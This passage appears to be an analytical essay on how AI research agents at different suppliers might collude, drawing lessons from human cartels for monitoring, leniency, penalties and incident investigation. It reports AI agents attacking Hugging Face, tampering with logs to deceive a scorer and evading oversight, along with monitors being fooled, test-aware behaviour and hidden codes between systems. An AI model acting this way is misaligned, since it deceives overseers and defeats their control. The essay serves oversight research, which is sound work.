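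Complete records are useful only if somebody reads them in time and the agents have not altered them. OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, the agents had also tried to tamper with logs to deceive the scorer. The *Frontier Risk Report* concluded that the four companies' agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made them hard to shut down.

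A laboratory also controls what outsiders learn about its research. For the public version of the November report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had separately compared the company's public risk report from August with private data and found that the report understated how much research was speeding up, which nobody without access to that data could have known. If a laboratory's staff missed collusion among its systems, or preferred not to publicise it, outsiders would have little chance of finding it.

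### What a market can see

The main advantage of a market is that some observers lose nothing by speaking up. A firm with its own staff can also notice an attack without a laboratory's permission. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI understood who the attacker was. Hugging Face had no access to OpenAI's logs, but it could see what was happening to its own systems, and it later counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

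A market can also offer more varied models, if clients insist on them, and it avoids giving one company control of the most capable research systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on how society should get ready for very fast AI progress, recommends keeping advanced AI available to many parties to avoid concentrating power. That reason would hold even if wide availability did nothing to prevent collusion.

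But Hugging Face was a victim, and most schemes that research suppliers might join have no victim who would notice quickly. If the data system leaks hints to the evaluation system, both suppliers get paid and the client receives a good report. No one sees all the traffic between the firms, and competition law may limit what they can tell each other. Their owners may also want to avoid a dispute. The investment firm Coatue helped lead funding rounds for both Cursor's maker and Anthropic, according to Freedom Bunker, so for a time it had little to gain if one embarrassed the other.

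Whether a single laboratory or a market of several firms is more likely to expose a scheme depends on how likely each firm is to hold enough evidence and how independent the firms are. As a rough calculation, suppose a laboratory has all the evidence, but its reviewers are copies of one model that together have a 50% chance of recognising and reporting the scheme. In a market, suppose each of five firms independently has a probability f of holding enough evidence, and a 50% chance of reporting the scheme if it does. The probability that at least one firm reports it is 1 − (1 − 0.5f)⁵, which is higher than the laboratory's 50% when f is above about 26%. If shared models reduce the five firms to three independent observers, this threshold rises to about 41%.

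For an attack on an outside company, f could easily be that high. For a code between two suppliers that can be understood only by comparing both firms' records, f may be close to zero, and the laboratory's complete logs are more useful than any number of extra observers. This suggests that dividing research among firms is safer against schemes that leave visible damage, while keeping it in one laboratory is safer against schemes that don't, as long as the laboratory's reviewers do not run on the model they are reviewing. Schemes without visible damage seem more likely in AI research.

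The spending data does not show what share of AI research each model does. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) finds that engineering accounts for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp can classify, but most engineering is not AI research, and work that a laboratory does with its own models never appears as a payment. Staff surveys are not a good substitute. Users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, while METR estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled. METR (2026) had already judged in May that an earlier staff survey was weak evidence about risk, partly because few people had answered it.

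The data also do not measure how often an AI company's evaluators run on the model they are evaluating, how many suppliers share a cloud host, or how many files pass between AI systems at different firms without a person reading them. The last figure matters most for collusion between firms, and each company could count only its own side of the exchange.

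## Human cartels and the remedies they suggest

Two suppliers whose systems collude against a client are in much the same position as two companies that secretly fix a price. Each holds only part of the evidence, and an outsider has to prove cooperation that both have reason to hide. A cartel is a group of competing firms that agree to fix prices, share out customers or limit output. Economists have studied hundreds of cartels, some of which lasted for decades, whereas the experiments on AI agents cover much shorter periods.

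### How long cartels last and what ends them

Many economists expected cartels to collapse quickly, because any member can raise its own profit by secretly undercutting the agreed price. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed the evidence and found that cartels lasted about five years on average. Many broke up within a year, but others survived for decades.

*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010), a later paper by the same economists, examines 81 international cartels that US or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7. A member's application for amnesty ended 17 cartels, evidence from another cartel case ended 13, and customers' complaints ended 7. Other investigations, some prompted by whistleblowers, ended 29. Growing competition from outsiders ended 7 and cheating ended only 6, although many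 other cartels survived cheating by their members.

Levenstein and Suslow then estimated how various features changed a cartel's risk of breaking up in a given year, either on its own or because a member asked for amnesty. In the table, a value of 2 would mean twice the risk and 0.5 would mean half.

| Feature | Relative risk of break-up |
|---|---|
| One more member | 0.94 (not significant) |
| A plan to compensate members that sell less than their share | 0.14 |
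| A trade association that helps to run the cartel | 0.22 |
| Retaliation against a member for cheating | 4.11 |
| A member that earns too little to pay its interest | 3.41 |
| The period after 1995, when enforcement became tougher | 4.17 |

Firms that had sold too much usually compensated by buying from firms that had sold too little, so an honest forecasting error did not start a price war. Retaliation was probably more a symptom of trouble than a cause. The estimates are based on only about 30 break-ups of this kind, so their exact sizes are uncertain.

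### Cartels and Drexler's conditions

These figures do not support Drexler's first condition, that more actors make collusion harder. The cartels had between 2 and 35 members, and the number had no measurable effect on how long they lasted. Levenstein and Suslow note that comparable studies of every period have found the same. Many large cartels relied on a trade association, which may have offset the disadvantage of size, and groups too large to reach any agreement would not appear in the data. Having more actors may therefore still make collusion harder to start, but a client should not rely on it to break up collusion already under way.

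Some cartel members cheat by taking more than their share but keep the cartel secret, and most cartels could tolerate this. A member or employee who goes to the authorities usually ends the cartel. The cartel in lysine, an animal feed additive, broke up in 1995 after Mark Whitacre of the food company Archer Daniels Midland had helped the FBI. Drexler's argument depends on defectors who go to the authorities, and on the authorities being able to act on what they report.

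All 81 cartels met in person, and about 80% exchanged figures on sales, production or prices so members could check on one another. That fits Drexler's view that limited communication disrupts collusion. But the authorities had convicted these firms of explicit agreements, so the sample leaves out any firms that colluded without talking.

Conflicting objectives also made cartels more likely to break up. A member near bankruptcy needs money immediately, and its presence more than tripled the risk. Similarly, Keppo and colleagues found that pairing a patient pricing agent with a short-sighted one lowered prices.

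Cartels were more likely to last when members could see each other's actions. Four-fifths of the cartels assigned territories or customers to particular members, which made cheating easier to trace. Hoffmann-La Roche, the largest producer of vitamin B2, could monitor a Japanese partner through government export statistics because no other member produced there. Giving each research supplier a different job has the same side effect. If the client receives a bad safety report, the data system can trace it to the supplier whose system wrote it.

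### The cartels that nobody caught

All these figures come from cartels that authorities discovered. Some economists thought such figures overstate how long cartels last, since short-lived ones may end unnoticed. Others thought they understate it, because cartels that escape discovery last longer. Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, showed that neither bias is inevitable. If every cartel has the same probability λ of collapsing in a year and the same probability ρ of being discovered, cartels last 1/(λ + ρ − λρ) years on average. Because authorities find the same fraction of surviving cartels at every age, discovered cartels have the same average duration as all cartels.

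Differences between cartels can bias estimates of how long they last. The average life of discovered cartels is too high an estimate if some cartels collapse much more easily than others, because fragile cartels often collapse before anyone finds them, and too low if some are much easier to discover. Harrington and Wei studied 224 US cartels formed between 1960 and 1985, which had lasted 5.8 years on average, and estimated that the average for all cartels was between 5.3 and 6.8 years. They estimated that a cartel had a 17% chance of ending in any given year, and cite an estimate of 4% for Finnish manufacturing cartels when cartels were legal there.

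The 17% combines the chances of discovery and collapse, which data on duration cannot separate. A 10% chance of discovery and an 8% chance of collapse would give about the same total as a 17% chance of discovery alone. Such data also cannot show how many cartels escape detection. Most of the published opinions collected in *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* are that authorities uncover between 10% and 33% of cartels, but this range is much less certain than the figures for duration.

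The bias could be far larger for AI systems, because some of their schemes may be much easier to detect than others. Suppose two kinds of scheme are equally common and each has a 10% chance of collapsing in a month. Investigators have a 20% chance per month of discovering the first kind, such as an attack on another company, but only a 1% chance of discovering the second, such as a code hidden in reports. They would eventually find about 71% of the first kind and 9% of the second. The schemes they found would have lasted 4.2 months on average, compared with 6.4 months for all schemes, and nearly nine in ten would be of the first kind. The known incidents among AI agents may be unrepresentative in the same way.

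### What leniency changed

Since 1993 the US Justice Department has offered automatic amnesty to the first cartel member that confesses before an investigation begins. Applications rose from roughly one a year under the old policy to two a month. The European Commission introduced a similar policy in 1996 and strengthened it in 2002. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reports that the truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel to the Commission.

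More confessions do not necessarily mean that cartels end sooner. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) covers 524 cartels that the Justice Department prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. In the part of the sample that could be analysed statistically, the stronger amnesty policy had no significant effect on break-ups, though there were some signs that fewer cartels formed. The fourfold increase in the risk of break-up after 1995 in the international sample seems to conflict with this, but other enforcement became tougher at the same time. The international sample also includes only cartels that were still active after 1990, so none could have ended before then, which exaggerates the contrast between the earlier and later years.

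A successful policy can also look like a failure at first. Harrington and Chang argue that tougher enforcement immediately destroys the weakest cartels. The authorities then discover cartels among the more durable ones that remain, so the average life of discovered cartels rises for a time. A client that introduced rewards for reporting might likewise find older and more serious schemes in the first year, which would not mean that the rewards had made things worse.

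Firms also choose which cartels to confess to. The chemical company Rhône-Poulenc, already in trouble over the vitamins cartel, gave the European Commission evidence about a cartel in methionine, another feed additive. That cartel had almost stopped affecting prices because a large producer, Monsanto, had refused to join. Rhône-Poulenc did not mention its cartel in methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the whole world market. A client that rewards reports of collusion should therefore expect the first reports to be about schemes that no longer benefit the participants.

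### What is different about AI systems

An auditor who has an AI system's saved state can do something very similar to rerunning a cartel meeting with one person replaced, which no competition authority can do. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, reports experiments in six settings built for the study, in which models behaved in worrying ways. The method was to read a model's reasoning for possible causes, then change the setting to see which explanation held up. An auditor could use the same method to tell a colluding evaluation system from a careless one.

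Private tests can also measure how readily a system would join a scheme. If it refuses a staged invitation in all 300 independent reruns, the auditor can be about 95% confident that it would accept less than 1% of the time in that setting, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The result means little if the system recognises the test. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, refused a secret channel whenever the prompt mentioned an outside evaluator, possibly because it recognised the test.

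Other differences favour the colluders. A supplier can delete or reset a system, which destroys evidence, and copies of a system that has caused trouble may already be running elsewhere. A fine has no obvious effect on a system that owns nothing. Training can make a system respond to rewards, but nobody can be sure that it will value those rewards in a new situation the way a company values money.

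### Penalties and rewards for reporting

Idowu and colleagues sort the remedies for human collusion into five groups (sanctions, leniency and whistleblowing, monitoring and auditing, market design, and governance) and propose an AI counterpart to each. Their work is conceptual and includes no new experiments.

An AI system that colludes might be penalised with a lower reward in training, the loss of some tools or memory, or exclusion from later projects. In one test that Idowu and colleagues describe, Chica and colleagues penalised simple learning programs for setting prices above the market average, and collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew. AI research has no equivalent of this average. A penalty for unusually good safety results would also punish an evaluator that had honestly tested an unusually safe model. A system might also learn to hide its collusion instead of stopping.

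A developer could evade exclusion by changing 1% of a banned model's parameters and offering it under a new name. To prevent this, the client would have to exclude every model built on the same base model, and would need suppliers to disclose which models theirs were built on.

Fining the supplier does not require knowing what its system values. If the supplier gains G from a scheme and keeps it, and the client discovers the scheme with probability q, a fine F makes the scheme unprofitable on average only if qF is greater than G. At the 10–33% discovery rate given in published opinions about cartels, the fine would have to be three to ten times the gain. But the supplier's managers did not choose the collusion, so the fine can work only by making them check their system more carefully, and it also gives them a reason to keep quiet about what they find.

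Leniency is meant to remove that reason. Suppose each of two suppliers gains 1 if both stay silent. The first to report gets 0 and the other loses 4. If both report, each has an even chance of being first and so loses 2 on average. A supplier then does better to report if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to do so. Two AI systems that always decide alike have no reason to race to report, because each gains 1 if both stay silent and loses 2 on average if both report. Leniency therefore works better between suppliers whose systems run on different models.

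Idowu and colleagues also suggest rewarding systems for reports that prove correct, and adding "shadow" agents whose only job is to look for collusion. They cite a proposal by Banerjee for pricing algorithms, which guarantees the revenue of whichever seller first abandons a collusive price, but they cite no test on research agents. Two systems could exploit such rewards by taking turns to collude and confess. Someone independent of the suppliers would also have to check the reports. Systems may not report collusion at all, as no agent in the Hugging Face incident alerted a human.

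### Monitoring, market design and governance

Monitoring would require every supplier to keep complete records of its system's messages, actions and memory. Idowu and colleagues recommend both random audits and audits prompted by warnings, so that systems cannot learn to predict when they will be audited. The hardest part is distinguishing cooperation from similarity, because systems with shared training may make the same choices independently. Regulators screen bids and prices for patterns that competition would not produce, but nobody has comparable records of honest AI research.

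Monitoring inside a single company has had at least one realistic test. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), a METR researcher spent weeks at Anthropic acting in place of a misbehaving AI model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors would have detected the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. This supports recording a system's reasoning as well as its actions. The test did not involve a second company, where half of the plan might have been out of the monitors' reach.

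Market designers try to make collusion difficult from the start. Buyers can use sealed bids, for example, which let a cartel member undercut its partners before they can respond. A client could similarly collect evaluators' verdicts separately, hide which supplier wrote each file, delay feedback and change which suppliers work together. Experiments support parts of this approach, since changing a partner's message history or hiding its prices made cooperation harder, but nobody has tested all these measures together on research services. The measures also obstruct honest work, and a system that can't contact anyone outside its task can't report a scheme it discovers.

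The history of cartels also suggests bringing in new suppliers. Levenstein and Suslow's survey found that new competitors and failed bargaining broke up cartels more often than cheating did. The vitamin B6 cartel ended after Chinese producers raised their share of the world market from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993. In research, a client could occasionally give a file to an evaluator that had never worked on the project. The newcomer would not know any code or habit that the others had developed, but it might still cooperate with them if it ran on the same model.

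Governance covers the rules and institutions around the systems. The people who train a system should not also set the threshold at which a monitor raises the alarm, and human operators should be able to stop every system at once. Across five firms, the contracts would have to allow this. Idowu and colleagues also want suppliers to document their models and training, which conflicts with hiding suppliers' identities from one another. The client could resolve this by having suppliers disclose the information only to the client. It could also ask suppliers to certify that their systems had no contact with the others, as some governments ask bidders to do. A certificate would not prevent collusion, but it would make it easier to hold a supplier responsible. Governance also includes written rules against collusion. Instructions of this kind are among the few governance measures that anyone has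 tested on AI agents, with mixed results.

### Records that firms will not share

Some schemes are visible only when somebody compares two firms' records. Suppose the data system privately noted a fault in 10 of 40 files, and the evaluation system tested 10 of the same 40 only lightly. Neither record would look suspicious by itself. If the two choices were unrelated, about 2.5 files would appear on both lists on average, and the chance of at least eight appearing on both would be about 1 in 43,000. An auditor could use such an overlap to decide which exchanges to rerun, but it would not prove collusion, because both systems might find the same files difficult.

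The suppliers in this example have to reveal only two lists of file numbers. In a real investigation, nobody would know beforehand which lists to compare, so the auditor would want much fuller logs. These contain source code, training methods and other customers' data.

Competition law is a second obstacle. Regulators have good reason to distrust exchanges of confidential information between competitors, since most of the cartels in the international sample relied on such exchanges. Several cartels sent their figures to Fides, a company in Zurich, which combined them and returned supposedly anonymous totals. A neutral body that collected logs from rival AI companies could look much like Fides to regulators. Suppliers with different jobs compete less directly, so the legal risk is probably greatest when a client hires several rival evaluators, or when the leading laboratories pool their records.

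AI companies already disagree about how much cooperation competition law allows. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks on safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one. The lawsuit concerns the pace of development, which affects what customers can buy, rather than the comparison of logs after a suspected fault. Regulators could publish guidance on which records firms may share for that purpose, and with whom.

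A trusted third party could compare the logs without showing either firm the other's secrets. METR already does part of this job, since companies give it information about their monitoring and their models' misleading reasoning. But a body that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. In March 2026, a flaw in an AI-written app exposed a METR researcher's server, and attackers stole a key to METR's account for public models (METR, 2026). METR believes the attackers in its recent security incidents reached no sensitive data, although they could in principle have accessed some sensitive model outputs.

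### Independent investigation of incidents

In July 2026 METR proposed that outside researchers investigate serious cases in which AI agents act against human intentions. It had already documented 44 incidents at major developers, including escapes from test environments and faked results. According to The Decoder, investigators would establish which models were involved, whether they deceived people, whether different instances colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, for example in particular training runs, and judge whether the developer's planned remedy addressed it. They might also retrain a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests a narrower one first to establish the basic facts.

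The inquiry into the Hugging Face incident followed only part of this plan. Greenblatt and the other investigators noted that they did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and that checking its claims was outside their task.

METR's proposal mainly concerns incidents at a single developer. If the data supplier's and evaluation supplier's systems had colluded, investigators would need both suppliers to preserve the systems' saved states and allow reruns, and either supplier could block the inquiry by refusing. The European Commission can inspect the premises of a suspected cartel member, but METR has no such power, so the client would have to include a right to investigate in all five contracts before the work began.
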